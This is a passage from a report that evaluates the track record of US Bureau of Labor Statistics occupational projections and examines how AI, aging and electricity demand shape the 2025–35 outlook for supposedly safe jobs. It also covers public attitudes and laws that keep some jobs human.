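| 2004–14 | 82% | 58% | 13.0% | 3.4% | 13.6 | 15.6 | 13% |
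| 2008–18 | 78% | 52% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.7 | 15.8 | 7% |
| 2012–22 | 77% | 67% | 10.8% | 13.2% | 17.1 | 17.8 | 4% |
| 2014–24 | 86% | not given | 6.5% | 12.9% | 19.6 | 21.1 | 7% |

For 2008–18, BLS was right about which occupations would grow faster than the economy only 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Its direction score for the same decade was 78%. On its own, that score would have made the projections look much more useful for comparing careers than they were.

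The Cleveland Fed attributes the rise to 86% to a change in BLS's scoring method, so the rise doesn't show that BLS got better at forecasting. In earlier rounds, BLS scored only the occupations whose official codes had not changed. For 2014–24, it converted the old categories to the new ones to include every occupation. The new method may also explain part of the rise in the share errors, so that rise is weak evidence that the job market is changing faster than it used to.

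An older and stricter test checked whether occupations grew by roughly the amount in the handbook. The 1990–91 edition used six categories, from "much faster than average" (at least 31% growth between 1988 and 2000) down to "decline". BLS's *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* (2003) reports that 87 of 338 occupations, or 26%, ended up in the predicted category. Picking categories at random would have got about 56 right. Another 100 occupations were one category away, but 77 were at least three away. For 12 of those 77, BLS projected much faster than average growth and the occupation shrank, or BLS projected a decline and the occupation grew much faster than average.

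Direction scores also don't show how often BLS missed a decline. Rosenthal, who ran the projections program, reviewed 348 occupations from the 1984–95 round. BLS got the direction right for 252 of them, or 72%. For 80 of the 96 it got wrong, BLS had projected growth but employment fell.

BLS had projected declines for only 39 occupations in that round. If the other 16 mistakes were projected declines that didn't happen, BLS correctly projected at most 23 of the 103 declines. Someone who predicted growth for every occupation would have been right about 70% of the time, almost as often as BLS.

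Rosenthal thought there had been "a reluctance to project employment declines". BLS changed its procedures and projected declines for 125 occupations in the 1996–2006 round. BLS may still be somewhat reluctant, since it expected 2 of the 22 broad occupational groups to shrink over 2014–24 and 4 did. A projection of slow growth is therefore weak evidence that an occupation won't shrink.

Large occupations are easier to project. In the 1984–95 round, the average error was 29% for occupations with fewer than 100,000 workers and about 12% for those with at least 500,000. This is some reassurance for people considering nursing or electrical work, which employ far more than 500,000, but the outlook for a small occupation such as dredge operator is much less reliable.

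### What outside researchers found

Atalay, an economist at the Philadelphia Fed, compared BLS projections with actual growth for about 100 occupational categories, measuring each category as a share of the workforce. The projections explained 16.3% of the variation in growth from 2000 to 2010 and 25.6% from 2010 to 2019.

Explaining 25.6% of the variation means a correlation of about 0.51. If growth rates and projections roughly follow a bell curve, the higher-projected of two randomly chosen categories would grow faster about 67% of the time. For the 2000s, it would do so about 63% of the time. The projections are useful, but a student who relied on them to choose between two occupations would still pick the slower-growing one about one time in three.

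Frey and Osborne's automation scores explained 18.5% of the variation in growth rates from 2010 to 2019, less than the BLS projections did. The two together explained 33.9%, which would raise the winning rate to about 70%. Atalay concludes that BLS could improve its projections by using academic research on automation. But the combined formula would probably do worse on a new decade, because Atalay fitted it to the same growth rates used to judge it.

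It is also unclear how much credit Frey and Osborne deserve. Their scores correlate strongly (0.79) with how routine a job is, which fits Coelli and Borland's results. So the lesson may be that BLS underestimated the decline of routine jobs, which economists had been writing about for years.

Atalay also tested an index of how easily employers could move a job abroad, another worry in the 2000s, and found that it explained only 6.5% of the variation. Anthropic notes that one well-known study classified about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, yet most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later. Forecasts built around one threat have often done worse than official projections, which themselves have a mediocre record.

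#### Projections for a single state

The Cleveland Fed ran a harder test, comparing projections with actual growth from 2014 to 2024 for 647 occupations in 36 states. It made the comparison by state because people usually look for work in one place. It tested the national BLS projections, each state's own projections, and a simple extension of each occupation's growth from 2009 to 2014.

| Projection | Correlation with actual growth | Average error (points) | Direction right |
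|---|---|---|---|
| National | 0.23 | 28.2 | About 60% |
| State | 0.27 | 28.5 | About 60% |
| Extension of 2009–14 growth | 0.04 | 34.7 | About 50% |

The average error of 28 points was more than three times the average growth of 8.3%. If a state's projection for electricians is 10% growth, an error of that size would mean that their number falls by 18% or rises by 38%. The average error was below 23 points in Connecticut and Wyoming and about 41 in Idaho. Part of the error may come from the employment counts themselves, which rest on small samples for many occupations in small states.

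The state offices know more about local employers, but their projections were no more accurate on average than the national ones. The Cleveland Fed decided to keep using national projections in its career tool because they cover more occupations.

#### Whether BLS beats a simple trend

An older test found that past trends are useful for forecasting, contrary to what the Cleveland Fed's result suggests. In *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, Bishop and Carter (1991) checked the projections that BLS published in 1981 for the rest of that decade. Across the major occupational groups, these were off by about 13 percentage points of growth on average. Bishop and Carter then tested a forecast that assumed each group's share of employment would keep changing as it had from 1972 to 1980. By 1989, the average error of this method was 6.5 points.

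BLS did so badly because it had recently switched to a new survey of employers and didn't yet have reliable trends from it. In most cases it therefore assumed that each industry would keep the same mix of occupations, but industries went on hiring more managers and professionals and fewer machine operators. The number of managers grew by 57%, compared with the 20% BLS had projected, so there were 3.4 million more of them than expected. In two earlier rounds, for 1966–75 and 1970–80, BLS had extended past trends within industries, and its errors were 59% and 45% smaller than if it had assumed equal growth for every group.

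The starting years probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. The Cleveland Fed's trend covers 2009 to 2014, when employers were cutting jobs and then rehiring after a severe recession, so much of the growth it projects forward was recovery. Bishop and Carter used a longer period and broad groups, whose trends are steadier. They also chose their method after the decade was over. When they tried adjusting for unemployment, which should have been better in principle, the error rose to 8.4 points.

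The longest test comes from the economist Maxim Massenkoff, now at Anthropic, who studied job outlooks from the 1940s to the 1990s. The Indicator reports that the third of occupations with the best outlook grew by 57% over two decades (about 2.3% a year), compared with 12% (about 0.6% a year) for the third with the worst. A bad outlook therefore usually meant slow growth, at least in a period when total employment was rising quickly.

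According to The Indicator, Massenkoff found that BLS projections were still informative after allowing for past trends. Anthropic's report says that official forecasts "have added little predictive value" beyond extending those trends. Both can be true if the projections add a small amount of information. For someone choosing a career, a chart of the occupation's employment over the past 20 years is probably nearly as useful as the official projection.

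#### Why the projections look too cautious

Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, argues that BLS usually gets the direction of change right but underestimates total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. Atalay's results support that figure. His regression of actual growth on projected growth has a slope of 1.079 and explains 25.6% of the variation. Dividing the slope by the square root of the share explained shows that actual growth rates were about 2.1 times as spread out as the projections. For the 2000s the ratio was about 2.3.

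The slope shows that when BLS projected 10 points more growth for one occupation than for another, the actual difference averaged about 11 points, so the changes BLS foresaw were about the right size. The extra spread in actual growth came from changes it did not foresee. Doubling the projections would have made many of the errors worse.

Heppner recommends that BLS publish a range for each occupation, which would show this uncertainty. From 1980 until the late 1990s, BLS published high and low versions of its projections, based on faster or slower economic growth. It stopped because few people used them and some mistook the gap between them for a margin of error.

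### What BLS projected for farm jobs

Farming is a good test because people then, as now, had reasons to think it safe. BLS published its first numerical projections in 1960, too late for the exodus from farms just after World War II but in time for another steep fall in farm employment.

The table combines figures from Rosenthal with figures from Bishop and Carter for 1966–75, 1970–80 and 1978–90. Most rows also include forestry and fishing, which are small by comparison.

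| Period | Projected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | −18% | −40% |
| 1960–75 | −38% | −43% |
| 1966–75 | −17% | −22% (to 1974) |
| 1968–80 | −33% | −21% |
| 1970–80 | −17% | −14% |
| 1978–90 | −13% | −8% (to 1989) |
| 1980–90 | −7% | −1% |
| 1984–95 | −4% | −1% |

BLS correctly projected a decline in farm employment every time, which was not difficult because it had already been falling for half a century. The size of the decline was much harder to predict. For every 100 farm workers in 1960, BLS expected 82 in 1970, but there were 60.

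The number of farm workers had fallen by roughly 32% a decade since 1940. Extending that trend would have come much closer to the actual 40% decline than the BLS projection did. BLS expected the decline to slow, but machines were about to take over cotton and tomato picking.

The projection for 1960–75 looks much better, but BLS published it in 1966, when it could already see part of the decline. For periods beginning in 1968 or later, BLS instead projected too steep a decline. By then most of the workers whom machines could easily replace had left, and those who remained were concentrated in jobs such as picking fruit.

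Some of the apparent error for 1968–80 may come from the data. The projected and actual percentages are 12 points apart, but Rosenthal puts the error in the number of workers in 1980 at only about 5%. That could happen if later revisions changed the count for 1968.

BLS beat the naive model for farming, fishing and forestry in all four recent rounds, from 2004–14 to 2014–24. This group consists mainly of hired workers, because official statistics count people who run their own farms as managers. The changes were also small, so this success is little evidence of whether BLS would foresee a sudden fall in tractor driving.

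A farm worker who read the 1960 projection would have learned that the occupation was shrinking, which was correct and useful, but he would have greatly overestimated his chances of keeping the job. The same could happen to a truck driver today if BLS projects a gradual decline and driverless trucks spread as quickly as the tomato harvester did.

### Errors from recessions and new categories

Recessions explain many of the largest errors in projected total job growth, so it helps to set those errors aside before blaming technology for a bad projection. For 2004–14, BLS projected 13.0% growth, but employment grew only 3.4% because it had not yet recovered from the Great Recession. Even so, BLS's error in projecting each occupation's share of employment was the lowest of the four recent rounds, and its lead over the naive model was the largest.

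Recessions still matter a great deal in construction. BLS did slightly worse than the naive model for construction occupations in 2004–14 and 2008–18, the rounds that included the housing crash, but better in the two rounds since. Because BLS assumes full employment at the end of the decade, its method could not show the risk that a recession, rather than automation, posed to an apprentice who started in 2005.

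A recession at the start of a projection causes the opposite problem. BLS (2022) warned that its 2021–31 projections showed fast growth in many industries partly because employment in 2021 was still low after the pandemic. Restaurants rehiring their former cooks would count as growth, even if there were no more cooks than in 2019.

Changes in job categories can make a correct projection look wrong or make it impossible to check. BLS projected employment in 687 occupations for 1980–90, but only 132 were still comparable by the end of the decade. Its largest error for a major group in that round was in sales, where it projected 22% growth and employment grew by 56%. Rosenthal thinks new definitions explain part of that error.

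The most dramatic recent miss may have the same problem. Heppner reports that the number of data scientists grew by 553%, while BLS had projected 23%. Demand certainly rose fast, but data scientists got their own category only in the classification that the government adopted in 2018. Some of the people counted as new data scientists had probably been doing similar work under another title, so the true growth is likely lower. Heppner argues that early signs of demand were visible, which suggests that BLS could still have projected more than 23%.

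BLS can also misjudge what people will want. In 1980 it projected fewer college teachers because there would be fewer Americans aged 18 to 24. That age group did shrink, but a larger share of it went to college, colleges also enrolled more older students, and the number of teaching jobs increased.

### Why health care went well

Health care is the best example of a change that BLS foresaw. The agency's projections for doctors, nurses and other practitioners were more accurate than the naive model's in all four recent rounds, and the error for 2014–24 was only 0.04 points. Aging is one of the easiest things to forecast because nearly everyone who will be over 65 in ten years is already alive and counted. Older people use more care, and no machine greatly reduced the labor needed to provide it during these decades.

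BLS projected rapid growth for registered nurses in the 1980s, but actual growth was even faster. An underestimate like this is good for people who have already trained as nurses.

The record is weaker for healthcare support, the group that includes nursing assistants and home health aides. BLS projections were more accurate than the naive model for 2004–14 but less accurate in all three rounds since. The 2018 classification moved personal care aides into this group, which makes the latest scores less reliable. Demand for aides is growing for the same reason as demand for nurses, but the projections are a less precise guide to how many aides there will be.

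BLS projects employment best in fields like health care, where demand changes slowly for reasons that are visible in advance and the way people do the work stays much the same. If capable care robots arrived, the population forecast would still be right, but the number of jobs per patient would change.

### Misses that technology helped to cause

BLS was clearly wrong about telemarketers. In 2010 it projected that their number would grow by 7% over the decade, but the number fell by almost half. Automated calling and online advertising both reduced the need for people on the phone, and Frey and Osborne had rated telemarketing as almost certain to be automated. Technology is probably not the whole explanation, though, since employers could also move the calls abroad.

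Retail sales is a more important miss because the occupation is so large. BLS expected employment to be stable, according to Heppner, but it began to fall after 2014. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) put the fall at 25% over a decade and think better online shopping technology is the likely cause. Customers bought the same goods in a way that needed fewer sales workers, even though machines had not taken over the work of serving customers in shops. Canneries made a similar change when they switched to tomatoes from places where machines could pick them.

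State projections also underestimated growth in the number of heavy truck drivers. Between 2014 and 2024, it exceeded the average state projection by more than 15 percentage points, which online shopping may also help to explain. Many people expected driverless trucks during that decade. Anyone who avoided the occupation for that reason would have missed a period of strong hiring, even if driverless trucks do arrive later.

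BLS projected that the number of secretaries would stabilize, even though it had been declining for a long time. Heppner considers this too optimistic and wants BLS to justify any departure from an established trend. In 1960, BLS also expected a long decline in farm work to slow down. Forecasters can always argue that the easy job cuts have already been made, and sometimes they are right, as they would have been about farm work after 1970.

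Past trends don't help predict the effects of a technology that is still too new to have influenced them. In the 1940s the handbook gave telegraph operators a reasonably good outlook, but the occupation later disappeared. Bishop and Carter found that their own trend method made a similar error and missed that microcomputers would slow the growth of clerical jobs. Businesses had bought only about 600,000 microcomputers by 1980, so employment records up to that year contained almost no sign of this slowdown.

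Employers have used AI in customer service and programming long enough for some effects to appear in employment data, so BLS analysts can include them. The robots that could affect plumbers and home care aides are still in trials or don't exist. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) for 2025–35 therefore contain much better information about how AI might affect office workers than about how robots might affect workers in supposedly safe manual jobs. A projection for electricians can be a fair estimate of building work and retirements and still leave out the effect of a repair robot that goes on sale in 2031.

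## What the 2025–35 US projections say about supposedly safe jobs

In August 2026 BLS projected that the United States would have 3.5% more jobs in 2035 than in 2025, but 4.0% fewer in office and administrative support. Most of the occupations people call safe are projected to grow faster than average. The main reasons are an aging population and rising demand for electricity, which have little to do with whether machines can do the work.

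The table includes some figures from the two previous rounds of projections, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Occupation | Period | Projected change | Jobs gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse practitioners | 2025–35 | +41.0% | over +120,000 |
| Home health and personal care aides | 2025–35 | about +20% | +847,300 |
| Software developers | 2025–35 | +10% | +174,700 |
| Electricians | 2025–35 | +9% | +75,900 |
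| Registered nurses | 2025–35 | +5.6% | +194,700 |
| **All jobs** | 2025–35 | +3.5% | +5.9 million |
| Office and administrative support | 2025–35 | −4.0% | −752,100 |
| Restaurant cooks | 2023–33 | +17.0% | +244,500 |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | 2024–34 | +4% | +22,700 |
| Teachers and librarians | 2024–34 | +0.6% | +62,200 |
| Farmers and farm managers | 2024–34 | −1% | −11,100 |
| Farm workers | 2024–34 | −3% | not given |

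Home health and personal care aides would account for about one in seven new jobs, based on figures in Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country*. Nurse practitioners, who have graduate training and can often prescribe drugs, are the fastest-growing occupation, but there were only 292,500 of them in 2023, according to BLS's *Occupations with the most job growth*. Registered nurses are more than ten times as numerous, so they would gain more jobs despite growing much more slowly (WageDex's *Registered Nurse Job Outlook*).

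Some of the other fast-growing occupations are small. BLS projects growth of 36.5% for solar panel installers and 29.5% for wind turbine technicians, but together they would add fewer than 15,000 jobs. These figures imply that the two occupations employ at most about 50,000 people today. Computer research scientists, another of the ten fastest-growing occupations, would gain 8,400 jobs, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade*.

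Net growth also leaves out most hiring. BLS's *Electricians* projects 72,700 openings a year, about 90% of them from people retiring or changing occupation. Even a shrinking occupation can have many openings. BLS's *Farmers, Ranchers, and Other Agricultural Managers* projects 85,500 a year, and MyFuture's *Agricultural Workers* gives 116,200 for farm workers. But these openings are less secure than existing jobs, because employers can cut them without layoffs.

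### How AI enters the projections

As in earlier rounds, BLS assumes that technology and output per worker will keep improving at about their past pace. BLS (2026) concedes in the technical note to the projections that its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advanced much faster.

BLS also assumes full employment in 2035, so its projections can't show AI causing mass unemployment. If AI raised output per worker equally in every industry, the method would project higher output but the same number of jobs. If AI raised it mainly in offices, the method would have to count the displaced workers in other industries. That could raise projected employment in care and the trades, even if the extra workers lowered pay there.

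Analysts account for AI in the projections mainly by adjusting a single occupation's share of an industry's jobs, which they do only when the evidence is convincing. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, most of the AI-related changes are in computing, arts and media, business administration and law. The projections for plumbers and care aides probably include almost no effect from AI.

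The adjustments go in both directions. In the 2024–34 round, BLS lowered the share of computer programmers because software was automating their work. It raised the share of training specialists because workers would need to learn new tools, including AI.

#### Insurance claims adjusters

Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, explain how BLS accounted for AI in its 2023–33 employment projections. One of their examples is the claims adjuster, who assesses damage to a house or car and estimates what the insurer should pay.

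Insurers already used drones to photograph damage without sending an adjuster. AI could turn the photographs into a first payout estimate and summarize the policy, so BLS concluded that insurers would need fewer adjusters for the same work. It projected that the number of adjusters would fall by 4.4%, from 345,200 to 330,000, while total employment would grow by 4.0%.

This is a small effect for a technology that can produce a first draft of the job's main work. If claims grew in line with total employment, each adjuster would have to handle about 9% more of them by 2033, or less than 1% more each year.

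An older case suggests that BLS can adjust its projections too little even when the evidence is good. In the early 2000s, digital cameras were clearly about to replace film, and BLS projected that the number of photo-processing workers would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014. It fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800. BLS did better with truck drivers in the 2010s. It judged driverless trucks too uncertain to include, and the number of drivers kept growing.

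### Whether the assumption fits AI progress in 2026

AI's abilities are improving much faster than a historical trend would suggest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey published in March 2026 by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, includes a "slow" scenario for 2030 in which AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. By December 2026, AI models could already often finish software tasks of that length, though the scenario also requires them to be as cheap and reliable as people.

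But BLS's assumption is about output per worker, which also depends on how quickly employers adopt AI. Only 15% of American workers used AI daily in May 2026, according to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a collection of crowd forecasts about jobs. BLS argues that occupations have usually changed gradually because employers take time to work out how to use new technology. It also has no data on which industries AI will speed up most, and calls any adjustment for this "highly speculative".

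Metaculus objects in its launch announcement for the hub that career guidance relies on backward-looking data, while AI can change far faster. It also says federal projections come out every two years, but BLS updates them every year, so it can correct some mistakes quickly. BLS projected 15% growth for software developers and testers in the 2024–34 round and 10% a year later. That correction came too late for students who had already chosen a degree based on the first number.

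BLS's caution is defensible for the next few years, because AI adoption has been slow so far. It is much harder to defend for 2030–35, since photo processing shows how fast an occupation can shrink once customers switch technologies. The projections are best read as estimates of what will happen if AI changes work no faster than earlier technologies did, not as evidence that change will be that slow.

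### Growth from aging, electricity and a lack of machines

Demand for nurses and aides comes largely from an aging population. BLS's *Registered Nurses* also mentions chronic conditions such as diabetes. Demand for electricians is less certain because it depends partly on AI. BLS expects data centers to increase the need for electricity, so a slump in AI investment would reduce demand for electricians.

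The last column of the table shows how much output per worker would have to rise each year, beyond the trend BLS assumes, to cancel the projected job growth. These figures leave out any increase in demand from lower prices.

| Occupation | Projected growth | Main source of demand | Extra output per worker that would cancel the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse practitioners | 41.0% | Aging, care by teams | 3.5% a year |
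| Care aides | about 20% | Aging, care at home | 1.8% a year |
| Software developers | 10% | AI, connected devices, security | 1.0% a year |
| Electricians | 9% | Power grid, data centers | 0.9% a year |
| Registered nurses | 5.6% | Aging, chronic disease | 0.5% a year |
| Plumbers | 4% | New buildings, repairs | 0.4% a year |

Software that saved each registered nurse 25 minutes of paperwork in an eight-hour shift would cancel ten years of projected job growth if hospitals used all the saved time to employ fewer nurses. They might use it to give better care instead. Canceling the growth projected for care aides would take a larger time saving, and aides have less paperwork to automate, so their projected growth is safer until machines can help people wash and dress.

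Plumbers have the smallest margin in the table. BLS's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* attributes their job growth to new construction and repairs in existing buildings. Prefabricated bathrooms could reduce the plumbing work in new buildings.

For some occupations, the projected growth looks doubtful because machines can already do part of the work. Solar installers are in strong demand, but the Maximo robot lifts and places panels on large solar farms. O\*NET's *Browse by Industry* lists agricultural equipment operators as growing "much faster than average" while crop laborers decline. This is probably because farms have been replacing hand labor with machines that need drivers, a trend that driverless tractors would end.

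The projected 17% growth in restaurant cook jobs similarly depends on kitchens still needing about as many cooks per meal. The number of farmers is still falling because farms are merging and buying better machinery, as they did in the last century.

BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects that rising demand will outweigh automation's effect on employment. If AI doubled each developer's output, customers would have to buy 2.2 times as much software for employment to grow by 10%, or 5.5 times as much if output rose fivefold. Demand for software may well be that elastic, but BLS has not shown that it is. In the 2023–33 case studies, Machovec and colleagues argued only that there was no clear evidence of productivity gains outweighing growth in demand.

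### Forecasts that assume faster AI

The main rival forecasts by occupation come from Metaculus, a website that scores people on how accurately they predict events. Anyone can register and forecast on its labor hub, and Metaculus offered $35,000 in prizes for the tournament behind it. Metaculus also employs five "Pro Forecasters" who have top scores on at least 75 settled questions and must explain their reasoning. By December 5, 2026, between 45 and 61 people had forecast each occupation's employment for 2035.

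In the first round, Metaculus reported that the "most AI-exposed" occupations would shrink by 17.2% by 2035 and the least exposed would grow by 4.6%. Those labels are misleading because Metaculus grouped the occupations by their forecasts, not by exposure scores. Each figure is an average of the three lowest or three highest forecasts, so a wide gap was inevitable. Software developers, financial specialists and sales representatives for services had the lowest forecasts. Nurses, restaurant servers and schoolteachers were among those expected to grow.

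The same calculation with the medians Metaculus showed on December 5 gives −9.6% and +6.9%. Some of that change may come from a different way of combining forecasts.

| Occupation | BLS projection | Metaculus median for 2035 | Middle half of the Metaculus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | +5.6% | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% |
| Construction workers | +6% | −0.7% | −16.3% to +11.6% |
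| Schoolteachers | +0.6% (2024–34, with librarians) | −3.3% | −13.1% to +4.3% |
| Software developers | +10% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |
| All jobs | +3.5% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |

BLS and the Metaculus forecasters disagree most about software developers. BLS's figure is above the middle half of the Metaculus forecast, so the forecasters see less than a one in four chance that employment will reach it. For construction workers, BLS's figure is well within the forecasters' range. The forecasters expect more growth in nursing than BLS does, even though they assume faster AI progress. In Metaculus' *Registered Nurses*, the Pro Forecasters mostly cite an aging population and the hands-on nature of care.

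Metaculus forecasters have become less confident in other physical jobs. From June 2026 to December, their median forecast fell from +4.7% to −0.7% for construction workers and from +8.2% to −1.8% for restaurant servers. More people were forecasting by December, so the change may partly reflect who took part.

A fall in jobs doesn't necessarily mean lower pay. The forecasters expect software developers' median hourly pay to rise by 9.7% by 2035, compared with 3% for all employees. Part of the developers' increase could be a statistical effect, since the median rises if employers stop hiring juniors.

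Further AI progress accounts for only about 3 points of the 5.7-point gap between the two forecasts of total employment. When Metaculus asked what would happen if AI stayed at roughly its 2026 level, the median forecast was 0.7% growth, still below the BLS projection.

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, proven forecasters and the public about the economy as a whole rather than individual occupations. If AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the survey's "rapid" scenario, the experts expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. The experts disagreed mostly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, so even a correct forecast of AI's abilities would leave the number of jobs uncertain.

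None of these groups has a record of forecasting occupations ten years ahead, and Metaculus acknowledges that the hub's questions cover a longer period than its usual ones. The hub's forecasts are most useful as a warning about software development, where they differ most from BLS's and where AI already does much of the work.

### How to read the figure for electricians

Employment of electricians is projected to grow by 9% from 2025 to 2035. This figure is more useful when compared with the 3.5% projected for all jobs, because a boom or recession could move both. In past projections, when two occupations were chosen at random, the one with the higher projection grew faster about two times out of three. The gap between 9% for electricians and 5.6% for registered nurses is too small to be much of a guide to which will grow faster.

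BLS's 1984–95 projections for large occupations were off by about 12% on average. An error of up to 12% either way in the current projection for electricians would mean between 789,000 and just over a million of them in 2035, compared with 821,000 in 2025. That ranges from a 4% fall to a 22% rise, and a larger error is quite possible. The range for a single state would be wider.

BLS projected 10.8% growth for electricians in 2023–33, close to its current figure, but its projection for software developers has dropped from 17.9% to 10%. The projection for electricians probably doesn't account for robots.

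The new demand for electrical work from the power grid and data centers is mostly for installation, which BLS notes is often simpler in new buildings than maintenance because the wiring is easier to reach. An apprentice who also learns to find electrical faults in old buildings would depend less on the projected 9% growth.

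## Jobs kept for people by law or by preference

Judges, clergy, doctors, therapists, teachers and performers may keep their jobs even after machines can do the work, if customers want a human being or the law requires one. An electrician's job, by contrast, is safe only until machines can do it. Exposure scores and job projections don't measure this protection, and some expert forecasts deliberately leave it out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers when machines would do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, but told them to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted on a jury.

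### Which jobs Americans would refuse to hand over

In 2025 Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each person rated about ten of them, first with today's AI in mind and then imagining AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The public supported automating 30% of occupations in the first case and 58% in the second, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

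Friis and Riley distinguish objections about performance, which fade as AI improves, from objections of principle, which don't. To measure objections of principle, they asked how morally repugnant it would be to use AI in each job, on a scale from 1 to 7. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post on the study, lists the jobs rated most and least repugnant.

| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
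|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Americans consider 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, off limits to AI however capable it becomes. They would accept automation in 58% if AI improved. They don't support automating the remaining 30% or so even with better AI, but don't rule it out on principle. Highly skilled occupations don't seem to be more protected, since biostatisticians score about the same as switchboard operators.

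The exact ranking is unreliable because each occupation got only about 25 ratings. If individual answers typically differ from the average by 1.8 points, each score has a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so the order of clergy and athletes could easily be reversed. But the gap between clergy and file clerks is far too large to be due to chance.

In the YouGov poll in the first section, most Americans rated AI below professionals at judging court cases. Better AI could remove that objection about performance, but the high repugnance score for judges suggests that many people would still object to AI in the role.

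Other surveys suggest that people often object to AI acting alone. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), people rated AI hiring decisions without human review as less acceptable (2.73) than relying on AI for spiritual guidance (3.03). Adding a human reviewer might satisfy much of the objection to automated hiring, and one reviewer can check many decisions.

*Why (not) use AI?* (2025) asked 197 people about ten uses of AI and found them less willing to accept AI that replaces a worker, such as a lawyer, than AI that gives them personal health advice. But if enough people take their health questions to AI, clinics will need fewer staff to answer them, even if those same people would oppose replacing the staff with AI.

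### What people do when they have a choice

Friis and Riley's respondents didn't have to pay for their preferences. Someone who objects to AI therapy in a survey might feel differently when a human therapist costs $150 an hour and has no openings for two months.

Public disapproval also doesn't stop a market from growing. In the survey that covered hiring, a car driving itself with nobody aboard scored only 3.43, not much better than AI spiritual guidance. Waymo has grown anyway, because it needs only enough willing passengers, not a majority. Similarly, if 20 of a therapist's 100 clients switch to AI, the therapist loses a fifth of the work, even though the other 80 refuse to use it.

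Chatbots already give much of the advice that people say should come from a person. Ibarra (2026) reports in *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* that people increasingly turn to them for help with their mental health. In a Pew survey discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, 66% of Americans said AI should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. Yet AI companions have become common enough for eleven states to regulate them. Not all of this use eliminates jobs, since many of these users would never have paid a therapist, and companion chatbots mostly compete with friends and television.

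Some evidence suggests that moral objections to AI change behavior. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes research by de Mello and colleagues in which people whose objections were one standard deviation stronger used AI 42% less. The objections came first, by up to 573 days, so people weren't just justifying an existing habit. But the research measured people's own use of AI, not how much extra they would pay for a human teacher or nurse.

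In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered an experiment that would ask roughly 1,500 American adults how much better, fairer or cheaper an AI judge would have to be before they accepted it, with and without human oversight. A donation task with real money would then test whether people act on their answers.

Surveys about whether people want humans in a job are probably a better guide to what will happen to judges and public school teachers than to therapists. A litigant can't choose a cheaper AI court unless the government sets one up, so voters can keep human judges by electing politicians who agree with them. A therapist's clients can each switch to an AI on their own, even if most people say they prefer human therapists.

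### What the law protects

Licensing is the broadest legal protection. It is illegal to practice medicine or law without a license, and so far only people can get one. Like a long apprenticeship, licensing also limits how many people can enter an occupation, so it protects pay as well as jobs.

Some states have gone further and banned AI therapy. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts six states with laws aimed at such chatbots. Moen omits Colorado and Maine and adds Utah, which permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts what they do with personal information. Moen counted only laws whose official text was available, which may explain part of the difference.

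SB 903, a California bill debated in 2026, would ban companies from advertising chatbots as therapy. It would also require a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice, according to *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026). Ibarra reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, wants to let AI handle administrative work and support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy.

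Laws like these protect therapists from products sold as therapy, but much less from a general chatbot that someone asks for advice after a divorce. They also allow therapists to use AI to become more productive. A therapist who spends a quarter of the week on notes and billing could see a third more clients if AI did all of that work, so the state would need fewer therapists unless more people sought treatment.

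Liability protects jobs less reliably than a ban does. If an AI system's mistakes cost a clinic more than a doctor's, the clinic has a financial reason to keep the doctor. Suppose a doctor's errors cost an average of $50 per patient and an AI system's cost $80. The clinic saves money with AI only if the system is more than $30 cheaper per patient to run. If the cost of the system's errors falls to $25, liability becomes a reason to use AI. The doctor then keeps the role only if the law still requires a named person to be responsible.

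### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing how far a state can loosen that requirement. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. Zach Boyd, who runs the office, told Fierce Healthcare that the lines between medical roles are "kind of sacred and legally defined", but that his department redraws such lines all the time (*Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*).

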